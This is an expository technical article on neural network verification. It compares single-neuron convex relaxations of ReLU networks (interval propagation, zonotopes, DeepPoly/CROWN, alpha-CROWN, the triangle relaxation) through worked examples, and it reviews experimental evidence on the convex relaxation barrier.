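# The expressive power of single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations in neural network verification

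## What a convex relaxation of a ReLU network computes

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input from some set. Much of the interest in it comes from image classifiers, where a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can change the label. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) shows a photograph of a giant panda that a standard classifier labels as a goldfish after such a change. Attack programs search for these changes, but if one attack finds none, a stronger one still might, whereas a proof that the label stays the same across the input set rules out every attack within that set.

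Proofs about large networks take a lot of computation, so most verifiers work with a simplified version of the network called a convex relaxation. How much information this simplification loses depends largely on how many neurons a single constraint may involve.

### The network and the question

A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which multiply their input vector by a weight matrix and add a constant vector, with ReLU layers, which apply ρ(v) = max(v, 0) to each coordinate. The input to a ReLU is called that neuron's pre-activation. The network is affine on any region of inputs where no neuron switches between zero and positive output, so overall it computes a continuous piecewise linear (CPWL) function. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking the pieces one at a time is infeasible for all but small networks, because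 the number of pieces grows too quickly.

A very small network will serve as the running example. It computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ρ(x − y), with x and y both between 0 and 1.

On the unit square, the network computes the maximum of x and y. It first forms a = x − y and b = y, then applies the ReLU to get c = ρ(a) and d = ρ(b), and outputs f = c + d. Since y is never negative on the unit square, d = y. If x exceeds y, then c = x − y and the output is x; otherwise c = 0 and the output is y. The true output range is [0, 1], with 0 reached at (0, 0) and 1 wherever either input is 1. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) both use this function as a test case.

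*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) defines the general verification problem as deciding whether, for a network f, a polyhedron X of inputs, a vector q and a threshold β, the maximum of q·f(x) over all x in X is at most β. Usually X is a box, meaning each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given picture by at most ε. The classifier outputs one score per class and picks the highest, so it is robust on X if the score of the original class minus the score of each rival stays positive throughout X, which gives one bounding problem per rival. Since q·f(x) is linear in the outputs, we can add q to the network as a final affine layer, and the task is then to find the smallest and largest values of the extended network's single output.

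A verifier is sound if its bounds always contain the true output range, and complete if it returns the exact range for every network. In Roth's account, a verifier that is sound but incomplete may fail to certify an input that is robust, but it never certifies one that is not.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The difficulty comes from neurons that can switch between outputting zero and passing their pre-activation through unchanged. Let l and u be lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation over X. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the neuron as unstable if l < 0 < u. A stable neuron either outputs zero on all of X or passes its pre-activation through unchanged on all of X, so it behaves like part of an affine layer. In the running example, a ranges over [−1, 1], so c is the output of an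 unstable neuron, while d is the output of a stable one.

With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k on/off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear conditions remain, and these can be checked in polynomial time by linear programming (optimising a linear function under linear inequalities). *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the search for a violating input is in NP, since one can guess the pattern and then solve the linear program.

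The search is also as hard as any problem in NP. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a short proof by translating 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a clause is evaluated by 1 − ρ(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 0 when all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise (a negated variable enters as 1 − r). The sum of these expressions counts the satisfied clauses. Because the network's inputs can be any real numbers, the network also outputs ρ(r − ½) + ρ(½ − r) − ½ for each input r, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these extra outputs zero and the count equal to the number of clauses. Bollig also shows that without the ReLUs, the same question about inputs and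 outputs becomes a linear program.

Papers correctly describe the problem as either NP-hard or coNP-hard, depending on whether they ask if some input violates the requirement or take the complement and ask if all inputs satisfy it. Neither version has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports and repairs gaps in the early proofs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that the "all inputs" version stays coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any fixed input set that contains an open set.

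These are worst-case statements, and complete verifiers exist. The leading ones use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. But complete verification can be slow. Roth cites Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, which can need several hours for a single data point on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons.

### Replacing the graph by a convex set

The graph of f over X is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in X. It bends wherever a neuron switches, so it is generally not convex, meaning that the midpoint between two of its points may lie off the graph. A convex relaxation is a convex set S that contains the graph. Mao and colleagues take S to be a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The verifier uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest output values in S, which are its bounds. These bounds are sound because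 S contains every true input-output pair, but they can be loose because S also contains pairs the network never produces. The requirement holds if the relaxed maximum is at most β. Otherwise, the relaxation does not determine whether it holds.

In practice the constraints also involve the values inside the network. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) keeps every affine equation and replaces only the equation "output = ρ(pre-activation)" with inequalities. For a pre-activation v between −1 and 1 and an output z, the triangle relaxation consists of z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ (v + 1)/2. The last inequality depends on the interval, so the verifier must first find an interval for each neuron. It works forwards, minimising and maximising each pre-activation in one layer, using the results to relax that layer, and then going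 on to the next. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may require millions of these sub-problems, which is why many tools use looser intervals that take less computation. Looser intervals give looser constraints in later layers, so errors can grow with depth.

Convexity alone does not cause a loss of precision. The convex hull of the network's whole graph, the smallest convex set containing it, would give exact bounds, because a linear function over a convex hull reaches its extremes at points of the original set. But computing this hull is no easier than solving the verification problem, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues observe. Relaxations therefore take hulls of small parts, such as a single neuron or a single layer, and intersect the resulting constraints, which loses precision. For example, a toy network from Mao and colleagues computes ρ(x) − ρ(x) for x in [−1, 1] using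 two separate neurons, so its output is always 0. Relaxing each neuron with its own triangle allows each neuron's output at x = 0 to lie anywhere from 0 to ½, independently of the other, so the computed range is [−½, ½]. A constraint involving both neurons can require their outputs to be equal, which reduces the range to 0.

Affine layers cause no such loss in most methods, because their equations are already linear and can go into the linear program unchanged. The exception is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Suppose the running example receives x in [2, 3] and y in [0, 1]. Then x − y is always positive, so no neuron is unstable and the network returns x, with range [2, 3]. IBP finds x − y in [1, 3] and y in [0, 1], adds the two intervals and returns [1, 4], because it does not keep track of the same y occurring in both terms.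 Any method that keeps the affine equations gets [2, 3].

### Which variables one constraint may mention

The most useful way to sort relaxations is by which variables may appear together in one constraint. The inequalities below are all valid for the running example on the unit square.

| Variables in one constraint | Example | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron's pre-activation and its output | c ≤ (a + 1)/2 | Single-neuron |
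| One neuron's output and all of that neuron's inputs | c ≤ x | Single-neuron for Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, multi-neuron for Baader and colleagues |
| Several neurons of one layer | c + d ≤ 1 | Multi-neuron, layerwise |
| Values from several layers | f ≤ x + y | Multi-neuron, cross-layer |

The disagreement over the name in the table matters because it affects which theorems apply. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their method single-neuron because it handles one ReLU at a time, but their constraints involve the neuron's separate inputs, while the triangle relaxation involves only their weighted sum. Theorems about single-neuron relaxations usually assume that a constraint links a neuron's output only to its own pre-activation, and theorems that assume this do not cover constraints on the separate inputs.

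"Layerwise" also has two meanings. The optimal layer-wise relaxation of Salman and colleagues is the convex hull of a whole activation layer, with each pre-activation ranging over its own interval independently of the others. Because each ReLU depends on only one coordinate, this hull splits into one triangle per neuron, so the relaxation is in fact single-neuron. Mao and colleagues let the pre-activations range over a polytope, which can encode relations between neurons, and take the layer's convex hull over that polytope. They call this relaxation P₁ and its counterpart over r consecutive layers Pᵣ, counting affine and ReLU layers separately. Both serve mainly as points of comparison. P₁ is the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, so if it fails on a network, every layerwise method does too.

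Constraints on more variables can be tighter but take longer to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the runtime overhead of multi-neuron bounds as significant and proposes computing them only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic.

### Tightness and expressivity

The tightness of a relaxation on a given network is measured by the gap between the range it computes and the true range. Expressivity concerns whether a given function can be computed by any ReLU network that the relaxation bounds exactly. Networks that compute the same function can get different bounds. The triangle relaxation returns [−½, ½] for ρ(x) − ρ(x), but it returns exactly 0 for a network whose weights are all zero, which computes the same function.

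Baader and colleagues define expressivity formally. A network h encodes a function f if h(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain. A set of networks can express a class of functions precisely under a relaxation if, for every function in the class, some network in the set encodes it and the relaxation's bounds for that network are precise. ReLU networks can encode every CPWL function, so an expressivity result identifies which of these functions can still be encoded when the bounds must be exact. This matters for training because a developer who finds that a relaxation is loose on one network can hope to train another network for the same task on which it is tight. But no choice of weights will give exact bounds for a function if the relaxation is inexact on every network that encodes it.

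"Exact" describes the output range, not the shape of the relaxed set. The triangle around ρ on [−1, 1] contains many points that are not on the graph, but its output range, [0, 1], is correct. A verifier may also compute exact bounds without establishing that they are exact. Mao and colleagues assume a linear program that returns the best bounds its constraints allow but does not indicate whether a real input attains them.

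What remains is the choice of input set, and here the literature uses two standards. Bounds can be exact on one input set, fixed in advance. Or they can be precise on all boxes, which is the standard Baader and colleagues build into their definition. In terms of expressivity the two read:

- All boxes: for the function f there is one network h whose computed bounds are exact on every box B.
- One input set: for the function f and a polytope X there is a network g that agrees with f on X and whose computed bounds are exact on X.

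Under the one-set standard, the network g may change with X. The all-boxes standard is harder to meet because a single network must work for every box. The network y + ρ(x − y) has exact bounds on [2, 3] × [0, 1] under every relaxation that keeps the affine equations, because its ReLU neuron is stable there. On the unit square the neuron is unstable, and whether the bounds are exact depends on the relaxation. Proving that some function has a network with precise bounds on all boxes is therefore stronger than proving it for one set, while proving that no network is precise on all boxes is weaker than proving that none is precise on one set. Baader and colleagues state their impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations in terms of all boxes. Mao and colleagues fix the polytope first when they show that P₁ can handle every CPWL function, so the two results are not directly comparable on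 their own.

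## Single-neuron relaxations, from intervals to the triangle

The common single-neuron relaxations differ mainly in the inequalities they place on the output z of an unstable neuron, given its pre-activation v and the interval [l, u]. They also differ in what they pass from layer to layer, which affects how much computation they need and how precise they are.

The comparison uses two networks from the previous section, y + ρ(x − y) on the unit square and ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1]. The two neurons in the second network are now called c and d. Every unstable neuron in either network has l = −1 and u = 1.

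### Interval bound propagation

IBP passes two numbers per neuron from layer to layer. For an unstable neuron, it keeps only 0 ≤ z ≤ u. For an affine layer with weight matrix W and constant vector b, the formula in Baader and colleagues is equivalent to mapping intervals with midpoints m and half-widths r to intervals with midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This requires two matrix products per layer, so bounding the network takes about twice as much computation as running it on one input.

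On the unit square, IBP bounds x − y by [−1, 1] and therefore ρ(x − y) by [0, 1]. It adds the interval for y, which is also [0, 1], and returns [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require both x − y = 1 and y = 1, so x would have to be 2, which is outside the square. For ρ(x) − ρ(x), IBP subtracts one interval [0, 1] from another and returns [−1, 1].

IBP is exact for a single ReLU. The range of ρ(x) on [−1, 1] is [0, 1], and IBP returns this interval, but some more elaborate methods do not.

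### Zonotopes: DeepZ and Fast-Lin

To keep track of how neurons depend on each other, a verifier can bound each ReLU by lines instead of constants. DeepZ and Fast-Lin, both published in 2018, use two parallel lines. With s = u/(u − l), an unstable neuron satisfies

s·v ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l).

The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin.

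Because the slopes are equal, we can write the band as z = s·v + t, where t is a variable that ranges over [0, −s·l]. Every neuron then becomes an affine expression in the network's inputs and the t-variables of earlier unstable neurons. The set of values such expressions can take is a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map. Affine layers only add and scale the expressions, so terms in the same variable can cancel.

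In the second network, this cancellation removes half the error. On [−1, 1] the slope s is ½, so c = x/2 + t₁ and d = x/2 + t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are each between 0 and ½. The output c − d = t₁ − t₂ has a computed range of [−½, ½]. For the maximum, ρ(x − y) = (x − y)/2 + t, so the output is (x + y)/2 + t and the computed range is [0, 1.5].

A neuron's expression has one coefficient for each network input and one for each earlier unstable neuron, so storage grows with the number of unstable neurons. Fast-Lin uses the same lines but works backwards from the output, as DeepPoly and CROWN do, so it does not carry these expressions forward. With the same intervals [l, u], the two procedures give the same bounds. Salman and colleagues also place Neurify in this group, and describe DeepZ as a large improvement on AI², an earlier verifier with a looser relaxation of the ReLU.

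The lower line runs below zero when v is negative. For the single neuron ρ(x) on [−1, 1], the zonotope's lower bound is x/2, which gives the range [−½, 1]. IBP gives the tighter range [0, 1] with far less computation. Neither region contains the other, so a verifier can run both and keep the tighter bound at each neuron.

### DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN keep the zonotope's upper line but let the lower line have a different slope:

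λ·v ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

Any such λ is sound, because λ·v lies below ρ(v) on both sides of zero. The two methods come from different papers, but Baader and colleagues call them mathematically identical. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduces CROWN, shows that Fast-Lin is a special case of it, and shows that choosing the lines separately for each neuron certifies robustness to larger input changes. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

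With two different slopes, a single affine expression no longer describes the neuron. The verifier instead stores two inequalities per neuron and substitutes backwards. To find an upper bound on some quantity, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the quantity as a linear expression in the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient by its lower line.
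3. Replace each pre-activation by the affine expression that defines it, and collect terms. The result is linear in the outputs of the previous ReLU layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs are left.

A lower bound works the same way with the lines in step 2 exchanged. The result is a linear function A·x + b of the input. If the input set is a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every coordinate, the largest value of this function is A·x₀ + b + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. No step needs a linear programming solver.

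For the maximum, the output is y + ρ(x − y). The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so its upper line replaces it:

y + ρ(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

The largest value is 1.5, at x = y = 1. The lower bound is y + λ(x − y) = λx + (1 − λ)y, which is never negative on the unit square and equals 0 at the origin, so the computed range is [0, 1.5] for every choice of λ.

The bound improves because the verifier substitutes all the way back to the inputs. If it had stopped at the pre-activation a = x − y and used the separate bounds a ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, it would have got y + (a + 1)/2 ≤ 2, as IBP does. Replacing a with x − y turns a/2 into x/2 − y/2, and the −y/2 cancels half of y.

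The verifier also uses this procedure to find l and u for every hidden neuron. Deeper neurons need more substitution steps, and Salman and colleagues report that the total computation grows quadratically with the number of layers. They also note that DeepPoly and DeepZ account for floating-point rounding. Otherwise, rounding can make a bound that is correct in exact arithmetic slightly too tight, and therefore unsound.

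### Choosing the slope

The usual rule picks λ from l and u to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. The area between the line λ·v and ρ(v) is λl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − λ)u²/2 to the right. The sum is linear in λ, so its minimum over [0, 1] is at λ = 0 if the interval reaches further to the left of zero and at λ = 1 if it reaches further to the right. Baader and colleagues accordingly describe DeepPoly as setting λ to either 0 or 1.

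On the symmetric interval [−1, 1], every slope leaves the same area. The output bounds for ρ(x) − ρ(x) are nevertheless quite different. In an upper bound on c − d, the verifier replaces c by its upper line and d by its lower line, which gives

c − d ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λx = ½ + (½ − λ)x.

The largest value on [−1, 1] is ½ + |½ − λ|. With λ = 0 or λ = 1, this maximum is 1 and the lower bound is −1 by symmetry, so DeepPoly returns [−1, 1] and is no better than IBP. With λ = ½, the terms in x cancel and the range shrinks to [−½, ½], which matches the zonotope's result.

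The order reverses for the single neuron ρ(x) on the same interval, where λ = 0 gives the exact lower bound 0 and λ = ½ gives −½. DeepPoly with slope 0 is therefore tighter than the zonotope on one network and looser on the other, so neither method is always tighter. The two networks also show that no rule based on l and u alone can always pick the best slope. Both contain a neuron with the interval [−1, 1], but the best slope is 0 in one and ½ in the other, because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output.

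Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as free parameters, one per unstable neuron, and search for the best values by gradient steps on a graphics processor. This method is usually called α-CROWN, after the symbol α for the slope. If L(x, α) and U(x, α) are the linear bounds that backward substitution produces, α-CROWN looks for

lower bound = max over α of min over x in X of L(x, α),
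upper bound = min over α of max over x in X of U(x, α).

(The paper prints the outer max and min swapped, which would select the loosest bounds.) The inner problem has a closed-form solution when X is a box, so the search never calls a linear programming solver. In the example above, a search that starts at λ = 0 raises the slope to ½ because doing so lowers the upper bound.

Each step takes about as much computation as another backward substitution and its gradient. Since every α in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, the verifier can stop after any number of steps and still have a valid result. It can also use different slopes for different bounds. For example, the upper bound on c − d depends on the slope for d, and the lower bound depends on the slope for c.

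### The triangle relaxation

The two lower lines with slopes 0 and 1 are both valid, so a verifier that can handle more than one lower inequality has no need to choose. The triangle relaxation keeps both:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ s·(v − l).

These inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a short proof. The graph consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u), and its convex hull is the triangle with corners at these three points. The first two inequalities exclude everything below the graph, and the third excludes everything above the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). No convex relaxation that uses only l, u and the pair (v, z) can be tighter.

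The same triangle appears inside exact solvers. A mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, can encode a ReLU exactly with a variable δ that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Besides z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v, the encoding has the constraints z ≤ uδ and z ≤ v − l(1 − δ). Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, and Gokavarapu shows that this gives the triangle relaxation. The constraint z ≤ uδ gives δ ≥ z/u. Since l is negative, substituting this into the other constraint on δ gives z ≤ v − l + lz/u, which rearranges to z ≤ s·(v − l), the triangle's upper line.

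For the maximum, the triangle does no better than the zonotope or DeepPoly. At x = y = 1 the pre-activation x − y is 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows anything up to ½. This gives an upper bound of 1 + ½ = 1.5 and a computed range of [0, 1.5]. The error comes from the upper line, which l and u determine, so choosing a better lower line cannot reduce it.

For ρ(x) − ρ(x), the triangle requires c ≤ (x + 1)/2 and d ≥ max(x, 0). Subtracting gives

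c − d ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(x, 0) = (1 − |x|)/2,

which is largest at x = 0, where it equals ½. Exchanging c and d gives the lower bound −½, so the range is [−½, ½]. Mao and colleagues print 1 and −1 as the triangle bounds for this network, but those are the IBP bounds. An output of 1 would need c = 1 and d = 0, and the upper line allows c = 1 only at x = 1, where the triangle forces d ≥ 1. Their point survives the correction, since the single-neuron bounds are still inexact.

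The following table collects the results, with s = u/(u − l) as before.

| Method | Region for an unstable neuron | ρ(x) on [−1, 1] | max(x, y) on the unit square | ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 ≤ z ≤ u | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Zonotope (DeepZ, Fast-Lin) | s·v ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l) | [−½, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−½, ½] |
| DeepPoly/CROWN, slope 0 | 0 ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l) | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
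| DeepPoly/CROWN, slope 1 | v ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l) | [−1, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| α-CROWN | α·v ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l), best α | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−½, ½] |
| Triangle | max(0, v) ≤ z ≤ s·(v − l) | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [−½, ½] |
| True range | z = max(0, v) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 |

Backward substitution no longer suffices for the triangle relaxation, which has two lower inequalities per neuron. To express every bound directly in terms of the inputs, a verifier would have to follow every combination of lower inequalities across neurons, and Baader and colleagues note that the number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth. A linear program avoids this growth by keeping the hidden neurons as variables, so it needs only three inequalities per unstable neuron, but the verifier then has to solve the program.

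Computing the tightest intervals requires solving two such linear programs for every hidden neuron. The programs within a layer are independent, so Salman and colleagues could spread them over a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. A common compromise is to compute the intervals with a method like DeepPoly and solve a linear program only for the output.

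### What optimised slopes can reach

α-CROWN and the triangle give the same ranges in the table, and this is no accident. The inequality z ≥ α·v is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower inequalities, with weight 1 − α on z ≥ 0 and weight α on z ≥ v. By linear programming duality, the best bound a linear program can give is also the best bound we can derive by adding up non-negative multiples of its constraints. Backward substitution with fixed slopes is one way of adding them up, so its bound can never be tighter than the linear program's. Xu and colleagues, relying on an equivalence from Salman and colleagues, state that with the same intervals [l, u] the best slopes reach the same bound as the linear program. A gradient search may stop short of the best slopes, but in principle it delivers the triangle's output bounds without a linear programming solver.

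The condition about the intervals matters because the slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons. α-CROWN can therefore improve l and u along with the output bound, while a linear program for the output alone keeps l and u fixed.

Adding a third ReLU to the second example shows the difference. Let v = ρ(x) − ρ(x) and let the network output z = ρ(v), which is again always 0. DeepPoly with slope 0 gives the interval [−1, 1] for v, so the triangle's upper line for the last neuron is z ≤ (v + 1)/2. The linear program still contains the triangles of the first two neurons, which imply v ≤ ½, so it returns an upper bound of ¾. If the verifier first optimises the slopes for v, the interval shrinks to [−½, ½] and the upper line becomes z ≤ (v + ½)/2, which lowers the upper bound to ½.

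This is why Xu and colleagues report that optimised slopes sometimes outperform "LP", their name for a linear program with fixed intervals. Using linear programs to compute the hidden neurons' intervals as well would also give ½ in this example. In general, α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than this full version of the triangle relaxation, because the full version, starting from the first layer, finds intervals at least as tight as those from any choice of slopes, and tighter intervals can only shrink the triangles in later layers.

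### Which methods verifiers run

Before 2020, most complete verifiers based on branch and bound computed the intervals with a fast method and bounded the output of each subproblem with a linear program. Linear programming solvers run poorly on graphics processors, whereas backward substitution consists mostly of matrix products and can process many subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues replaced the linear programs with backward substitution using optimised slopes, and measured a speed-up of around 30 times over basic verifiers that used linear programs and up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time. Their verifier still calls a linear programming solver occasionally to check whether a combination of case splits is possible.

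Mao and colleagues count this verifier among the state-of-the-art complete methods, and write that existing branch-and-bound verifiers all use single-neuron relaxations to bound their subproblems. Some of the tools they cite add constraints on several neurons to tighten these bounds. IBP is usually too loose to verify a network that wasn't trained for it, but Baader and colleagues report that all the leading certified training methods build on it.

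## How much the best single-neuron relaxation loses on trained networks

Among relaxations that link each neuron's output only to its own pre-activation, the triangle relaxation gives the tightest bounds when every interval is computed by linear programming. Better slopes and faster solvers cannot improve on these bounds. Salman and colleagues called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier", a term later papers adopted. They proved that the limit also holds for verifiers based on Lagrangian duality, then measured the resulting loss of precision on trained networks.

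### Why dual methods meet the same limit

A dual method assigns a number, called a multiplier, to each equation of the network. It then drops the equations as constraints and, for each one, adds the multiplier times the difference between the equation's two sides to the quantity being bounded. The network's true values satisfy every equation, so any multipliers give a valid bound, and the verifier searches for those that give the tightest one.

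Wong and Kolter applied this idea in 2018 to the relaxed problem, in which the triangle replaces each ReLU. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound then equals the bound from the relaxation, provided that the functions bounding each activation have finite slopes. Wong and Kolter's algorithm computes multipliers in a single backward pass instead of searching for the best ones. This pass is the same calculation as backward substitution in Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the slope of the lower line.

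Dvijotham and colleagues, also in 2018, took the dual of the original problem without first relaxing the ReLU. Salman and colleagues' main theorem is that this still gives exactly the same bound as the best layer-by-layer relaxation if every nonlinear layer is non-interactive, meaning that no input to the layer affects more than one of its outputs. ReLU layers satisfy this condition because each output depends only on its own pre-activation. Max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of an image, satisfies it only if the windows do not overlap.

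The maximum of two numbers shows why the exact ReLU does not help. To bound y + c from above, where a = x − y and c = ρ(a), the dual method maximises

y + c + μ(x − y − a) + λ(ρ(a) − c)

over x and y in [0, 1], a in [−1, 1] and any real c. Because c is unrestricted, the maximum is finite only if λ = 1, and c then cancels. What remains splits into two separate problems:

- The largest value of μx + (1 − μ)y on the unit square is 1 for any μ between 0 and 1.
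- The largest value of ρ(a) − μa on [−1, 1] is the larger of μ and 1 − μ.

The best choice is μ = ½ (values outside [0, 1] do worse), which gives a bound of 1 + ½ = 1.5. This calculation used the exact ReLU, but the triangle gives the same bound. That is because ρ(a) − μa is linear in the pair (a, ρ(a)), and a linear function has the same maximum over a graph as over the graph's convex hull, which here is the triangle. The same argument works for a whole layer because non-interactivity splits the problem into one small problem per output.

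### The experiment

Salman and colleagues compared three ways of computing certificates on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). LP-ALL solves the triangle relaxation in full, using linear programs for both the intervals and the output. LP-LAST takes the intervals from Wong and Kolter's algorithm and solves linear programs only for the output. LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's algorithm throughout and gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. The project took 22 CPU-years because it required roughly 100 million separate jobs.

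They also ran two methods that do not depend on the relaxation. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), is an attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong label and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves. The second is an exact mixed-integer solver, which they ran with a one-hour limit.

Some of the networks were trained normally, some were trained adversarially on examples found by PGD, and some were trained directly on Wong and Kolter's bound so that the relaxation would be tight on the finished network.

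### How many robust images the relaxation misses

The first measurement is of robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some change of at most ε to each pixel. Every successful attack raises the lower bound, and every certificate reduces the upper bound. The following results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Training | ε | PGD, lower bound | Exact solver | Full triangle, upper bound | Wong and Kolter, upper bound |
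|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

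A range for the exact solver means it ran out of time on some images, but its results still give a lower bound on the relaxation's own error. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, but the full triangle relaxation can only prove that it is at most 61.59%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but the relaxation can't prove it. Solving the relaxation fully instead of using Wong and Kolter's quick bound lowers the proven bound by about 10 percentage points, much less than the remaining gap of at least 27 points.

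On the networks trained on the relaxation, by contrast, the full triangle comes within 3 points of the exact answer at ε = 0.1 and within half a point at ε = 0.3, where it is closer than PGD. However, a tight bound is of limited use at ε = 0.3, because the network's robust error is nearly 60% and it misclassifies 39% of the test images even when they are unperturbed.

### How large a change the relaxation can rule out

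The second measurement is of an image's minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest ε at which a change to the pixels can alter the label. Binary search over ε gives an upper bound when run with PGD and a certified lower bound when run with a verifier. Salman and colleagues used ten images from each dataset. The table shows the mean bounds for some of their networks, and its last column gives the median percentage by which the full triangle's bound falls below PGD's.

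| Network | Training | Wong and Kolter | Full triangle | PGD | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 61% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 44% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | On the relaxation | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 26% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 33% |
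| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | On the relaxation | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 43% |

For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the gap ranges from roughly 33% to 80%, which means that PGD's bound is 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The paper's often-quoted range of 1.5 to 5 comes from these networks. For MNIST networks trained on the relaxation, the factor is below 1.5. The paper gives a range of 1.5 to 2 for CIFAR-10, but the medians in its own table correspond to factors between about 1.3 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, training on the relaxation does not consistently narrow the gap, which is sometimes larger than after adversarial training.

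The full triangle relaxation does little to close these gaps. On all but one of the MNIST networks, it closes less than a fifth of the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and PGD's mean bound. α-CROWN, which came out a year later, could not have improved much on this, because with well-chosen slopes its bounds would lie between Wong and Kolter's and those of the full triangle.

Two features of the experiment can make the gap look larger than it is, though both effects are far too small to explain a factor of 5. First, PGD may miss the smallest harmful change, so the true distortion may be below PGD's bound. This effect is probably minor, since PGD missed fewer than 3% of the test images in the robust-error experiment wherever the exact solver finished. Second, the search for the certified bound stopped at a resolution of 5% of Wong and Kolter's value, so it can slightly understate what the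 full triangle can prove.

### What the limit does not cover

The results apply to methods that relax each neuron over its own interval. Salman and colleagues identify three ways these methods lose precision. The methods treat the pre-activations in a layer as if they could vary independently, compute later intervals from earlier ones that are already too wide, and lose a little more precision at every unstable neuron.

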